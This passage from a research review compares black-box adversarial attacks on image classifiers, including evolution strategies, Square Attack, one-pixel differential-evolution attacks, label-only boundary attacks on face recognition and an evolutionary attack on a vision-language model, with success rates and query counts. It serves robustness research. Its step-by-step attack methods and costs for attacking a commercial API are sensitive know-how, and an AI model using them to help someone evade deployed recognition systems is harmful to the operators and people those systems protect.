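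Roith and colleagues gave NES 50 samples per step, in mirrored pairs. It failed on 1.6% of images on Inception-v3 and 0.2% on ResNet-50, compared with about 13% and 10% in Qiu and colleagues' experiment. Roith and colleagues also started from the clean image, used the margin as fitness in untargeted attacks, normalised the gradient estimates and added momentum. They say they cannot attribute the gap to any particular difference in set-up, but the number of samples probably explains much of it.

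The targeted results differ even more. NES succeeded on 99.2% of images on ResNet-50 when Roith and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries, but on only 4.24% after 10,000 queries in Qiu and colleagues' experiment. The higher limit explains little of the difference, because half of Roith and colleagues' successful attacks needed at most 5,305 queries. A well-configured NES therefore comes much closer to CMA-ES than it does in Qiu and colleagues' table.

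The (1+1)-ES can do well without a population, but its results also depend heavily on its set-up. Meunier and colleagues ran it with Gaussian draws and 30 tiles per side on Inception-v3, and it succeeded on 87.6% of images, 18 percentage points more than in Qiu and colleagues' test. Both groups used cross-entropy, an ε of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Meunier and colleagues started from no perturbation and used tanh to keep values within the budget, while Qiu and colleagues started from standard normal values and clipped them. If pixels run from 0 to 1, those starting values are on average 16 times as far from zero as the clipping limit. A small step then rarely changes a tile's sign, so after clipping the network usually receives the same image as before.

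*Evolution Attack On Neural Networks*, an older comparison, shows that population size can even reverse the ranking of the algorithms. Each attack on a handwritten-digit classifier ran until the network gave the label it had originally ranked second most likely, so the algorithms differed only in the size of the perturbation they needed. The table gives the average L2 size of these perturbations (smaller is better). OpenAI ES is a close relative of NES, and PEPG is another method that estimates a gradient from samples.

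| Population | CMA-ES | Genetic algorithm | OpenAI ES | PEPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.46 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 1.83 | 1.79 | 1.66 | 1.77 |

CMA-ES was clearly best with 25 candidates and worst with 100. On CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many variables, the larger population did help, reducing the average perturbation size from 3.43 to 2.83.

### Easy attacks and hard ones

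Meunier and colleagues tested more optimisers, all on Inception-v3 with an ε of 0.05. The untargeted attacks used 10,000 images and up to 10,000 queries per image, and the targeted attacks used 1,000 images and up to 100,000 queries per image. The table covers searches with 50 tiles per side and cross-entropy as fitness, plus Moon and colleagues' local search, which shrinks its tiles during the search. In the "all images" column, each failure counts as 10,000 queries.

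| Optimiser | Untargeted success (%) | Queries, successes | Queries, all images | Targeted success (%) | Queries, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 99.2 | 630 | 705 | 100 | 6,662 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 98.7 | 623 | 745 | 94.0 | 6,768 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, corners only | 97.4 | 485 | 732 | 64.2 | 8,957 |
| Moon and colleagues' local search | 98.4 | 702 | 851 | 100 | 7,184 |
| Cauchy (1+1)-ES | 97.3 | 510 | 766 | 83.2 | 9,789 |
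| Gaussian (1+1)-ES | 92.8 | 661 | 1,333 | – | – |
| Differential evolution | 76.0 | 699 | 2,931 | – | – |
| Random search | 38.2 | 527 | 6,381 | – | – |

In the untargeted attack, CMA-ES has the lowest average number of queries when failures are included, though it looks slow when only successes are counted. Its lead over the Cauchy (1+1)-ES is small and depends on the fitness function. When the margin replaces cross-entropy, the average, again including failures, is 548 queries for CMA-ES and 463 for the Cauchy (1+1)-ES, although CMA-ES still succeeds on slightly more images (99.4% against 98.8%).

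On networks that are easier to fool, the Cauchy (1+1)-ES needs fewer queries than CMA-ES. With 30 tiles per side, it needed a median of 19 queries on ResNet-50 and 8 on VGG-16, compared with 138 and 72 for CMA-ES. Both methods succeeded on at least 99.6% of images. Differential evolution did badly by comparison. Meunier and colleagues suggest that it is too slow to reach the best perturbations, which lie infinitely far away under the tanh formula.

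CMA-ES's advantage over the Cauchy (1+1)-ES grows as the attack gets harder. In the untargeted attack on Inception-v3, the gap between their success rates grew from 2 percentage points to 8 when the perturbation budget shrank to 0.01, with CMA-ES succeeding on 80.4% of images and the Cauchy (1+1)-ES on 72.1%. In the targeted attack, the gap was 17 points.

Full CMA-ES also did better than the diagonal version in the targeted attack, with a success rate of 100% compared with 94.0%. Meunier and colleagues attribute this to the greater precision of the full algorithm, which takes much longer to run. Learned correlations are very unlikely to be the reason, because with Hansen's default settings, even 100,000 queries would replace less than 0.1% of the covariance matrix for 7,500 variables. The full version was therefore still sampling from an almost spherical distribution. The diagonal version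 adapts the scale of each variable much faster and may have narrowed the search too early along some variables.

Roith and colleagues add consensus-based optimization (CBO) to the comparison. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack, again with an ε of 0.05 and a coarse grid of tiles. The CMA-ES figures come from Meunier and colleagues, who did not run the targeted attack on VGG-16.

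| Optimiser | Untargeted, Inception-v3 | Untargeted, VGG-16 | Targeted, Inception-v3 | Targeted, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,388 | 729 | 10,164 | 4,662 |
| CBO | 417 | 140 | 14,478 | 3,591 |
| CMA-ES | 630 | 219 | 6,662 | – |

CBO was the fastest in the untargeted attacks, partly because its particles start spread over the permitted box, so one of the first random patterns often fools the network. NES starts at the clean image and moves away from it in steps. Each step takes 51 queries, 50 for the samples and one to check the new point, so its median of 715 queries on ResNet-50 is only 14 steps.

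In the targeted attack on Inception-v3, CBO needed the most queries and failed on 3.5% of images, compared with 1.7% for NES and none for CMA-ES. Roith and colleagues suggest this may be because CBO moves its particles towards a weighted average of points inside the box, and so away from the boundary, where the few successful targeted perturbations may lie. They conclude that CBO suits easy attacks, but targeted attacks are not always hard. CBO beat NES in the targeted attack on VGG-16. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, which has only nine wrong labels to choose from, CBO averaged 494 queries, compared with 840 for diagonal CMA-ES and 1,823 for NES, and none of the three failed.

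### Square Attack

A much simpler search does better than CMA-ES in untargeted attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues call it Square Attack, and its L-infinity version works as follows:

1. It covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and changes each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. It picks a square at a random position and sets the change in each colour channel of the square to +ε or −ε, again at random.
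3. It queries the network and keeps the new square if the correct class's lead over the other classes has shrunk. Otherwise it restores the previous image.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the label changes or the queries run out, making the squares smaller on a fixed schedule.

With a limit of 10,000 queries, each square covers 5% of the image at first, or about 50 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph. The area halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries and four more times after that, until the squares are 3 pixels wide. The search keeps only its current image and doesn't use earlier results to choose which squares to try next.

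Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with published attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an ε of 0.05. Square Attack averaged 197 queries per success on Inception-v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. CMA-ES averaged 630, 270 and 219 on the same networks. Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images on Inception-v3 and on none for the other two networks, so its lead does not come from leaving hard images out of the average. However, Square Attack used the margin as its fitness function, while the CMA-ES figures are for cross-entropy. With the margin, CMA-ES averaged 491 queries on Inception-v3, still two and a half times as many as Square Attack.

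They then changed one part of the method at a time on ResNet-50. Every version fooled the network on all 1,000 images, so the query counts are directly comparable.

| Pixels changed together | Signs within a channel | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | All the same | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
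| Rectangle | All the same | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | All the same | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | All the same | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels into a square matters most, reducing the average from 339 queries to 73 when the signs are the same and from 401 to 153 when they are independent. The stripes mainly help on easy images, where they cut the median from 26 queries to 11. On VGG-16 the median for the complete attack was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images.

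Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the advantage of squares to how convolutional networks process images. The first layer slides small filters over the image, and a filter can respond most strongly to a change that covers its whole window. For a given number of changed pixels, a square contains the most complete windows. With 100 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, a 10 × 10 square contains 64 windows, a 5 × 20 rectangle contains 54 and a 2 × 50 strip contains none.

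This argument covers only a filter's largest possible response, which occurs only when the signs of the changes match the signs of the filter's weights. When all the changes in a square have the same sign, a filter whose weights sum to zero, such as a simple edge detector, responds only along the square's border. The measured query counts are therefore better evidence for squares than the theory is.

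### Good moves and learned distributions

Square Attack is close to a (1+1)-ES, because it keeps one current image and accepts a random change if it helps. It differs from the usual version in the kind of change it tries. The table above shows that this choice alone can alter the average number of queries by a factor of more than five. On undefended convolutional networks, knowing in advance which changes tend to work evidently helps more than what CMA-ES can learn about an image in a few hundred queries.

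Roith and colleagues tested the same idea in a different algorithm, CBO. Adding random squares to its particles cut the average number of queries from 417 in the tiled space to 227 on Inception-v3, and from 250 to 96 on ResNet-50. Square Attack still needed slightly fewer queries on both.

The modified CBO still moves its particles towards their weighted average. In 50 attacks on Inception-v3, Roith and colleagues found that this took fewer queries on average than letting each particle search alone, so combining candidates helped somewhat even with good moves. Giving most of the weight to the best particle worked best. An even average blurs the squares, so many pixels no longer change by the full ε.

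CMA-ES beats the Cauchy (1+1)-ES by a wide margin on targeted attacks, but even on this harder task, an attack can do almost as well as CMA-ES without learning a distribution if its moves are well chosen. Moon and colleagues' local search does this. It also succeeded on every image, with 7,184 queries on average compared with 6,662 for CMA-ES.

CMA-ES has the advantage that an attacker can use it without a theory of what the network is sensitive to, and can apply it to camera positions or light settings as well as tiles. For an untargeted L-infinity attack on a convolutional network, the attacker already has such a theory, and Square Attack uses it better.

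### Transformers and vision-language models

Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 date from 2014 to 2016. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which work on patches of the image instead of sliding small filters over it. An attack designed around such filters might work less well on transformers.

Square Attack's starting pattern of stripes may be less effective against networks that aren't convolutional. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to them, and all three ImageNet networks in their comparison were convolutional.

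The squares have a better chance of carrying over, because ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, first applies the same linear map to each patch of 16 by 16 pixels. This is equivalent to a large filter that moves 16 pixels at a time. A square 50 pixels wide can change every pixel in four to nine of these patches at once.

Other kinds of black-box search succeed on transformers, though some need more queries than on convolutional networks. *GreedyPixel* (2025) describes a greedy search over the colours of individual pixels. With no limit on how far each colour could change, the search fooled a ViT-Base on every image, using 1,620 queries on average. It fooled VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, on 99.9% of images with an average of 477. BruSLe, an earlier attack that changes few pixels, needed 1,509 queries on the transformer and 391 on VGG-19. Both searches took three to four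 times as many queries on the transformer. *STROKE* (2026) reports high success rates within a few thousand queries on three transformers, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B. Its attack covers about 2% of the image instead of slightly changing every pixel, so its results do not translate into an ε.

These results show that transformers are vulnerable to gradient-free search in general, but not how CMA-ES, NES and the (1+1)-ES would rank on them. Much of the speed of evolution strategies on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 comes from random tiled noise. If transformers resist this noise better, attacks on them are unlikely to reach medians as low as 20 queries. Success rates on transformers are probably still high with a few thousand queries.

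CMA-ES did less well in *Optimistic Gradient Learning with Hessian Corrections for High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization* (2025). On an ImageNet model, it made rapid progress at first but did not converge to a satisfactory adversarial image on its own. Using its result as the starting point for EvoGrad, a method that learns to estimate the gradient, gave the benefits of both methods. The attack also had to keep the distance from the original image small, which is a different task from changing the label within a fixed ε. The result suggests that CMA-ES is better at finding a rough solution in many dimensions than at refining it.

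*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines evolution with gradients to attack Florence-2, a vision-language model. The attack tries to make the model treat one object as another across four tasks, including captioning and object detection. It keeps nine perturbations at a time, improves each with gradient steps, and then selects, mutates and mixes the best. It also evolves a set of text representations close to the object's true category and pushes the perturbed image away from them.

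The method reached an average success rate of 69.8% over the four tasks, compared with 54.4% for PGD. Confining PGD to the area of the object raised its rate to 56.3%, and adding the evolving population of perturbations raised it further to 65.3%. Replacing the genetic algorithm in the full method with differential evolution made little difference (69.3%), but replacing it with a particle swarm lowered the rate to 62.1%.

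The comparison does not show that evolution itself was responsible, because applying gradient steps to nine perturbations takes more computation than applying them to one, as PGD does. Lin and colleagues support their method with a theorem: if each of K independent starting points has probability p of reaching a strong perturbation, at least one does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With nine starting points and a p of 10%, that is 61%. But the formula applies equally to nine separate PGD runs with no selection or mixing, which would be the natural control.

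The attack also needs the model's gradients and uses an ε of 32/255, four times the usual limit on CIFAR-10. Its results therefore provide little evidence about whether CMA-ES could fool a vision-language model using only queries and a smaller ε.

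## Searching for a few pixels to change

An attack that may change only a few pixels has to find the right positions as well as the right colours. CMA-ES is no longer the best method for this task, and differential evolution (DE), which did badly when changing whole images, becomes one of the better ones. For a single pixel in a small image, though, trying every position can take less computation than running DE.

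### One step of differential evolution

Su and colleagues start with 400 candidates, each made up of a position and a colour. The positions are uniformly random, and the colours come from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. In every generation, DE makes one child for each of the 400 places in the population:

child = A + 0.5 × (B − C),

where A, B and C are different candidates picked at random. One online copy of the paper prints a plus sign between B and C. This must be a misprint, because every child would then land below and to the right of A.

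The table works through one step on a CIFAR-10 image.

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 20 | 160 | 40 | 90 |
| B | 18 | 9 | 250 | 130 | 30 |
| C | 10 | 15 | 90 | 170 | 110 |
| 0.5 × (B − C) | 4 | −3 | 80 | −20 | −40 |
| Child | 16 | 17 | 240 | 20 | 50 |
| Current holder of the place | 25 | 6 | 30 | 220 | 140 |

Suppose the attack is meant to make the network label a cat as a dog. To test a child, the program colours the pixel in column 16, row 17 red and queries the network. If the child's dog score is 0.11 and the current candidate's is 0.08, the child replaces it. If the child scores lower, the current candidate stays. Many versions of DE also mix the child's numbers with the current candidate's, but Su and colleagues leave this step out.

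DE has no step size to adjust, because the spread of the population sets the length of its steps. At first B and C are usually far apart, so children land all over the image. Once the candidates cluster around a good spot, B − C is small and the search refines the position and colour there. If they cluster around two spots, some differences still move a child from one to the other.

The search runs for at most 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries. On CIFAR-10 it stops early if the target class scores above 50%. On ImageNet, where Su and colleagues ran only untargeted attacks, DE instead lowers the correct class's score and stops when that score falls below 5%.

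### How often one pixel is enough

Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks on the standard CIFAR-10 test set and on a 300,000-image version from Kaggle, a data-science competition website. The Kaggle version includes blurred, rotated and clipped images and some with random bad pixels. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Network | Kaggle, untargeted | Kaggle, targeted | Standard, untargeted | Standard, targeted |
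|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 68.71 | 19.82 | 22.60 | 3.56 |
| Network in Network | 72.85 | 23.15 | 35.20 | 4.93 |
| VGG-16 | 63.53 | 17.09 | 31.40 | 6.00 |

Altering one pixel changed the label that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, gave to 16.04% of 150 ImageNet images. The wrong labels had an average score of only 22.91%.

The Kaggle rates are two to three times the standard ones. Su and colleagues point to the networks' higher accuracy and confidence on the cleaner standard images, which is probably the main reason. The choice of Kaggle images explains only a little of the gap. That experiment included images that the networks already misclassified, and treated the network's own answer as the correct label. The All Convolutional Network misclassified 13.06% of Kaggle images, but even if the attack worked on all of these, it must also have worked on 64% of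 the rest. The method of counting also makes little difference. On the standard images, counting an image as fooled if any of the nine targeted attacks worked gave 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%, close to the results of direct untargeted attacks.

Later papers quote different figures for CIFAR-10, mostly because the paper itself changed. In the first version, from October 2017, Su and colleagues report success on 73.8% of test images, with an average confidence of 98.7%. Akhtar and Mian quote 70.97% and 97.47%, presumably from an interim version. The three Kaggle rates in the table average 68.36%. A later text by Su and colleagues gives 67.97%, which is the average if the rate for Network in Network is 71.66% instead of 72.85%. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) quotes the 71.66% rate.

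The last two averages describe the Kaggle images. The better figure to quote is the 29.7% average over the three networks on the standard CIFAR-10 test set. A follow-up, *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019), reported a similar rate for a ResNet, using the same DE settings to fool it on 33% of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly. LeNet, a much older and smaller network, failed on 59%.

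Su and colleagues also compared DE with random changes on the Kaggle images. Random search succeeded on 49.70% of images for the All Convolutional Network, 41.72% for Network in Network and 15.57% for VGG-16. They report that both methods had 80,000 evaluations, but also that random search made 100 attempts per image, so it is hard to tell how much of DE's lead comes from better searching. The second figure is more plausible, because with 80,000 attempts random search would have tried each of the 1,024 positions about 78 times, and DE could hardly have succeeded four times as often on VGG-16. If random search made only 100 attempts, DE had a far larger budget, and pixels that change the label must be quite common in images shown to the first two networks.

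### Why position is hard for a Gaussian search

Colour is an easy variable for an evolution strategy, since a slightly redder pixel usually changes the classifier's scores only slightly. Position is harder because pixel coordinates are whole numbers. The program has to round a value such as column 16.3, so every position that rounds to the same pixel gives the same fitness. The fitness jumps at the border between two pixels, and a good pixel may lie next to a useless one.

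Roith and colleagues represent the position with two numbers between 0 and 1, which the program multiplies by the image's height and width and rounds down. In a 224 × 224 photograph, each pixel covers 1/224 of the range, or about 0.0045. Their default standard deviation for NES is 0.001. If the mean is at the centre of a pixel, about 95% of the samples fall in that pixel and give no information about where to move the mean.

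Widening the Gaussian, on the other hand, makes it sample the pixels near its centre less often. With a standard deviation of 10 pixels, only about one sample in 630 would hit the central pixel, so a mean exactly on the best pixel would look little better than one nearby. The search is a bit easier in practice because a successful change often still works one pixel away, as Vargas and Su found. In the DE runs by Su and colleagues, the fitness sometimes improved smoothly and sometimes jumped between generations.

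If this explanation is right, searches that keep candidates in many places should beat those that sample around one point. Roith and colleagues tested several searches on 1,000 ImageNet images, with up to 10,000 queries per image for Inception-v3 and VGG-16 and 40,000 for AlexNet. The table gives the success rates of untargeted one-pixel attacks, and the median number of queries in successful attacks on AlexNet.

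| Search | Inception-v3 (%) | VGG-16 (%) | AlexNet (%) | Median queries, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DE | 7.1 | 11.1 | 15.4 | 785 |
| Consensus-based optimization | 7.5 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 310 |
| Cauchy (1+1)-ES | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 18 |
| Consensus hopping | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1,225 |
| NES | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 52 |

The results follow the expected order. DE and consensus-based optimization both keep a scattered population, and their results on AlexNet differ by only four images in a thousand. NES and consensus hopping sample around a single point and rarely succeed. The Cauchy (1+1)-ES also has a single point but occasionally makes long jumps, and it tends to succeed within a few dozen queries or not at all.

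These searches differ in more than the number of places they explore, so the table can't isolate the effect of that number. Running NES with several widths, including some of many pixels, would show how much of its failure comes from its very narrow default. The comparison also omits CMA-ES. DE's 15.4% on AlexNet confirms the 16.04% that Su and colleagues had measured on far fewer images.

### When to try every pixel

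A simpler method is to try all eight extreme colours at every position, like Wu and colleagues' search for training-time pixels, but with a query for each combination. This takes

8 × 32 × 32 = 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image, and

8 × 224 × 224 = 401,408 queries on a 224 × 224 photograph.

On CIFAR-10, the full search needs fewer evaluations than DE, for which Su and colleagues report averages of 16,000 for the All Convolutional Network, 12,400 for Network in Network and 20,000 for VGG-16. Each query in the full search also returns the scores of all ten classes, so one pass can cover all nine targeted attacks, whereas DE needs a new search for each target.

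Real networks are not linear, so the full search could miss a pixel that works only with an intermediate colour. Running DE on the images where the full search fails could find such pixels, and would also measure how often intermediate colours are needed.

On the larger photograph, by contrast, DE averaged 25,600 evaluations on AlexNet, about 6% of the full count. Its limit of about 40,000 is too low to try even one colour at each of the 50,176 positions. At Clarifai's price, a full search would have cost about $14 for a CIFAR-10 image and $957 for a photograph. Roith and colleagues also argue that an attacker whose query limit exceeds the full count should run the full search.

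Exhaustive search over two pixels is infeasible even on CIFAR-10, because there are 523,776 pairs of positions and 64 colour combinations for each pair, or about 33.5 million candidates.

### More pixels, or fewer queries

Su and colleagues extended DE to several pixels by giving each pixel its own five numbers. On the Kaggle images, changing three pixels instead of one raised the untargeted success rate against the All Convolutional Network from 68.71% to 86.53%, and the targeted rate from 19.82% to 40.57%.

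More pixels also allow fainter changes. In the one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, the average change per colour channel was between 123 and 145 on the scale from 0 to 255, so the altered pixel often stands out. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes a five-pixel version whose fitness function also accounts for the size of the colour changes. The average change fell to 19.39 per channel, which even when added up over five pixels is less than the change to the single pixel.

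An alternative is to test pixels one at a time and then combine the best. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, call this CornerSearch, after the corners of the cube of possible colours. It works as follows:

1. It tries all eight extreme colours at every position, and stops if any of them changes the label.
2. For each wrong class, it ranks the one-pixel changes by how far they raise that class's score relative to the original class. It also makes one ranking for any wrong class.
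3. It combines two changes drawn at random from the top 100 of a ranking. The chance of drawing rank i is (201 − 2i)/10,000, so the first change is 199 times as likely as the hundredth.
4. It tries 1,000 combinations from each ranking, then moves on to three pixels, four pixels and so on, up to 50.

On CIFAR-10 this takes 8,192 queries for the first step, then up to 10,000 for each number of pixels tried. Ranking pixels separately misses their combined effects, but the random combinations partly make up for this.

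Croce and Hein compared CornerSearch with five other attacks on a Network in Network classifier, using the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Their pixel counts cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | Access | Success (%) | Mean pixels | Median pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | Black-box | 99.56 | 2.75 | 2 |
| Pointwise Attack | Black-box | 100 | 4.63 | 3 |
| LocSearchAdv | Black-box | 97.32 | 38.4 | – |
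| SparseFool | White-box | 100 | 16.10 | 12 |
| Carlini–Wagner | White-box | 100 | 16.55 | 11 |
| JSMA | White-box | 100 | 54.5 | 47 |

The Pointwise Attack starts from an image that already fools the network and restores as many of the original pixels as it can. LocSearchAdv starts with a few pixels and adds more. Its figures come from its own paper because its code and networks were not available. CornerSearch changed the fewest pixels, and half of its successful attacks changed at most two. This is consistent with the one-pixel results on standard CIFAR-10, where changing one pixel could change the label for fewer than half of the images.

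Croce and Hein write that their sampling beats sophisticated evolutionary algorithms, but the table includes neither the DE attack nor any other population search of that kind. It does show that gradients do not guarantee a sparse perturbation, since all three white-box attacks changed several times as many pixels.

CornerSearch becomes slow on larger images. Against a ResNet-50 that classified ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, it succeeded on 93.26% of images and changed a median of 50 pixels out of 50,176. It took an average of 953 seconds per image, while SparseFool took 17 seconds but changed a median of 101 pixels.

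Sparse-RS, a later random search, skips the pass over every pixel. It starts with a random set of pixels in extreme colours, replaces some of them at each step, and keeps the new set if the fitness improves. This is close to a (1+1)-ES that moves by swapping pixels, so it doesn't need to treat position as a continuous variable.

For one-pixel attacks, a program can also learn which pixels to test first. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) starts from a template for an attack program with some conditions left blank, which a tool called OPPSLA fills in automatically. The resulting programs matched or exceeded the best earlier success rates, often with a tenth of the queries. The paper also reports that these programs work on other classifiers, whereas DE starts afresh for every network and image. Building a program is therefore worthwhile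 if the attacker has many images to attack.

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies published since 2017. The researchers report that DE is still the most common choice for one-pixel attacks. They criticise the field for testing on too few datasets, often very simple ones, and for measuring success inconsistently, and they call for more work on transformers. They also say that one pixel can "reliably" cause confident errors, which is too strong as a general claim. In the 2026 experiments by Roith and colleagues, the best search fooled Inception-v3 on only 7.5% of ImageNet images. Attacks that succeed on most large photographs, such as STROKE, change many more pixels.

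### Robustness to few pixels and to many small changes

Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, argue that a robustness test needs both a few-pixel attack and an L-infinity attack. They prefer the limits these attacks use to an L2 limit, which does not control how the change is spread over the image.

In their example, an L2 change of 356 made a picture unrecognisable, although changing one pixel can produce a larger L2 value. They give the one-pixel maximum as 765, but that is the sum of the changes to the three channels. The maximum L2 value is 255 × √3, or about 442, which is still above 356, so the example holds.

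To choose a search method, Kotyan and Vargas used DE and CMA-ES to attack a ResNet and CapsNet, a network that groups its units into "capsules", on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives success rates in percent. A budget of 3, for example, lets the few-pixel attack change up to three pixels and the L-infinity attack change each value by up to 3/255.

| Attack | Network | Search | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
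| Few-pixel | ResNet | DE | 24 | 70 | 75 | 79 |
| Few-pixel | ResNet | CMA-ES | 12 | 52 | 73 | 85 |
| Few-pixel | CapsNet | DE | 21 | 37 | 49 | 57 |
| Few-pixel | CapsNet | CMA-ES | 20 | 39 | 40 | 41 |
| L-infinity | ResNet | DE | 5 | 23 | 53 | 82 |
| L-infinity | ResNet | CMA-ES | 33 | 71 | 76 | 83 |
| L-infinity | CapsNet | DE | 11 | 13 | 15 | 23 |
| L-infinity | CapsNet | CMA-ES | 13 | 34 | 72 | 97 |

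CMA-ES wins all eight L-infinity comparisons, most by a wide margin. Kotyan and Vargas suggest that DE lets some variables converge too early. If all candidates have the same value for a variable, the B − C term in the formula for a child is zero there, so no child can change that variable. CMA-ES keeps drawing new values for every variable.

Kotyan and Vargas consider CMA-ES and DE equal on the few-pixel attack, with the same number of wins, but in their figures DE is ahead in six of the eight comparisons. Several gaps are too small to mean much with 100 images, but on ResNet DE leads by 12 points with one pixel and by 18 with three. This is the expected result if pixel position is hard for a Gaussian search to optimize. The difficulty affects CMA-ES much less than NES, probably because CMA-ES can adapt its step size and has only five variables per pixel.

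They then attacked more networks, mainly with CMA-ES, including a ResNet adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations. The next table gives success rates in percent for four of the networks. CapsNet's few-pixel rates are the same as those for DE in the previous table.

| Network | Clean accuracy | 3 pixels | 3/255 | 10 pixels | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 92.67 | 52 | 71 | 85 | 83 |
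| ResNet, adversarial training | 87.11 | 52 | 12 | 86 | 57 |
| All Convolutional Network | 88.46 | 31 | 70 | 77 | 75 |
| CapsNet | 79.03 | 37 | 34 | 57 | 97 |

Adversarial training cut the success rate of the L-infinity attack at 3/255 from 71% to 12%, but the three-pixel attack worked as often as before. CapsNet, by contrast, was more vulnerable to the L-infinity attack at the largest budget, which fooled it on 97% of images, compared with 57% for the ten-pixel attack. These networks would therefore rank differently depending on which of the two attacks was used to evaluate them.

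Two attacks with similar success rates can also succeed on partly different images. On the ordinary ResNet, the ten-pixel and 10/255 attacks succeeded about equally often, but around 17% of the images were vulnerable to only one of them.

Croce and Hein's results support the argument that defences work best against the kind of change they were trained on. They trained the same network in several ways, then used a different attack, CornerSearch, to change up to ten pixels in each of 500 images. Robust accuracy was 2.2% after ordinary training, 10.8% after adversarial training with an L-infinity budget, and 46.0% after adversarial training on few-pixel perturbations. The few-pixel version also had slightly higher clean accuracy than the L-infinity version (82.31% against 79.90%).

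Kotyan and Vargas (2022) acknowledge in *Adversarial robustness assessment* that neither test covers attacks that shift or rotate the image, so a classifier that passes both may still be vulnerable to them.

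## Searching with labels only, and for one perturbation that fits many images

When a service returns only labels, a search that starts from the original photograph cannot rank its candidates, because almost every small change gets the same label and there are no scores to compare. Universal perturbations are hard to search for because their quality depends on thousands of images, but it is practical to test each candidate on only a few.

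### Starting from a misclassified image

An attacker can roughly estimate a candidate's score by adding random noise to it many times and counting how often the label changes. The label-only version of NES does this, but 25 queries for each of 40 candidates add up to 1,000 queries per step, as Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*.

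The usual answer is to start from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random noise, and bring it closer to the original. The Boundary Attack, as *BlackboxBench* (2023) describes it, makes random changes to such an image and gradually reduces the distance while the label stays wrong. The fitness to minimise is

f(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖₂ if the network misclassifies x′, and infinity otherwise,

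where ‖x′ − x‖₂ is the L2 distance to the original image x. The distance varies smoothly and costs no query, so the attacker needs the network only to check that the label is still wrong.

Because CMA-ES uses only ranks, it copes well with the sudden jump to infinity, which in NES would swamp the differences in distance.

Ranking does not remove the difficulty of searching over many variables, however. Dong and colleagues prove that when the step size is fixed, the chance that an unbiased random step brings the image closer to the original falls at least as fast as 1/n², where n is the number of variables. For a round Gaussian, a step whose length is a fraction r of the remaining distance brings the image closer only if its component towards the original exceeds about r√n/2 standard deviations. A face image of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values, so a step a tenth of the remaining distance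 would need a component of 9.7 standard deviations, which practically never happens. About 17% of steps a hundredth of the remaining distance would bring the image closer, but only slightly, and some of those would restore the correct label.

Dong and colleagues therefore add a pull towards the original image to every step. They set its strength with the one-fifth rule, which increases the pull when more than one in five recent candidates succeeds. The rest of the method is a (1+1)-ES with a diagonal covariance matrix. It searches a 45 × 45 grid that is scaled up to cover the face, and each step changes only a twentieth of the variables, favouring those with high variance.

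They added these parts one at a time in an attack meant to make SphereFace, a face recognition network, treat two photographs of the same person as different people. The table gives the mean squared change per pixel value after 10,000 queries, and the uniform change that would produce the same mean.

| Version | Mean squared change | Equivalent change per value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed round distribution | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.1/255 |
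| With covariance adaptation | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0/255 |
| With selection of variables as well | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3/255 |
| Complete method, on the 45 × 45 grid | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5/255 |

Covariance adaptation reduced the squared change by only 8%, while the coarser grid reduced it by 80%. The Boundary Attack reached a squared change of 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ with the same number of queries. After 100,000 queries the two methods were close, at 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ for the Boundary Attack and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for the evolutionary method, so the main advantage of the evolutionary method is that it needs fewer queries.

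### Moving along the boundary

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) divides label-only attacks into random searches and attacks that estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the correct label and the others (the normal). Tajima and Ono (2024) combine the two approaches in *EvolBA*, using diagonal CMA-ES.

They found that the ordinary update of the mean causes trouble at the boundary. The best-ranked candidates lie closest to the original, so their average tends to cross into the region where the network is right. EvolBA uses the labels to choose a safer direction:

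1. It samples 117 candidates around a point on the boundary. Here even tiny changes can alter the label, so the labels carry information.
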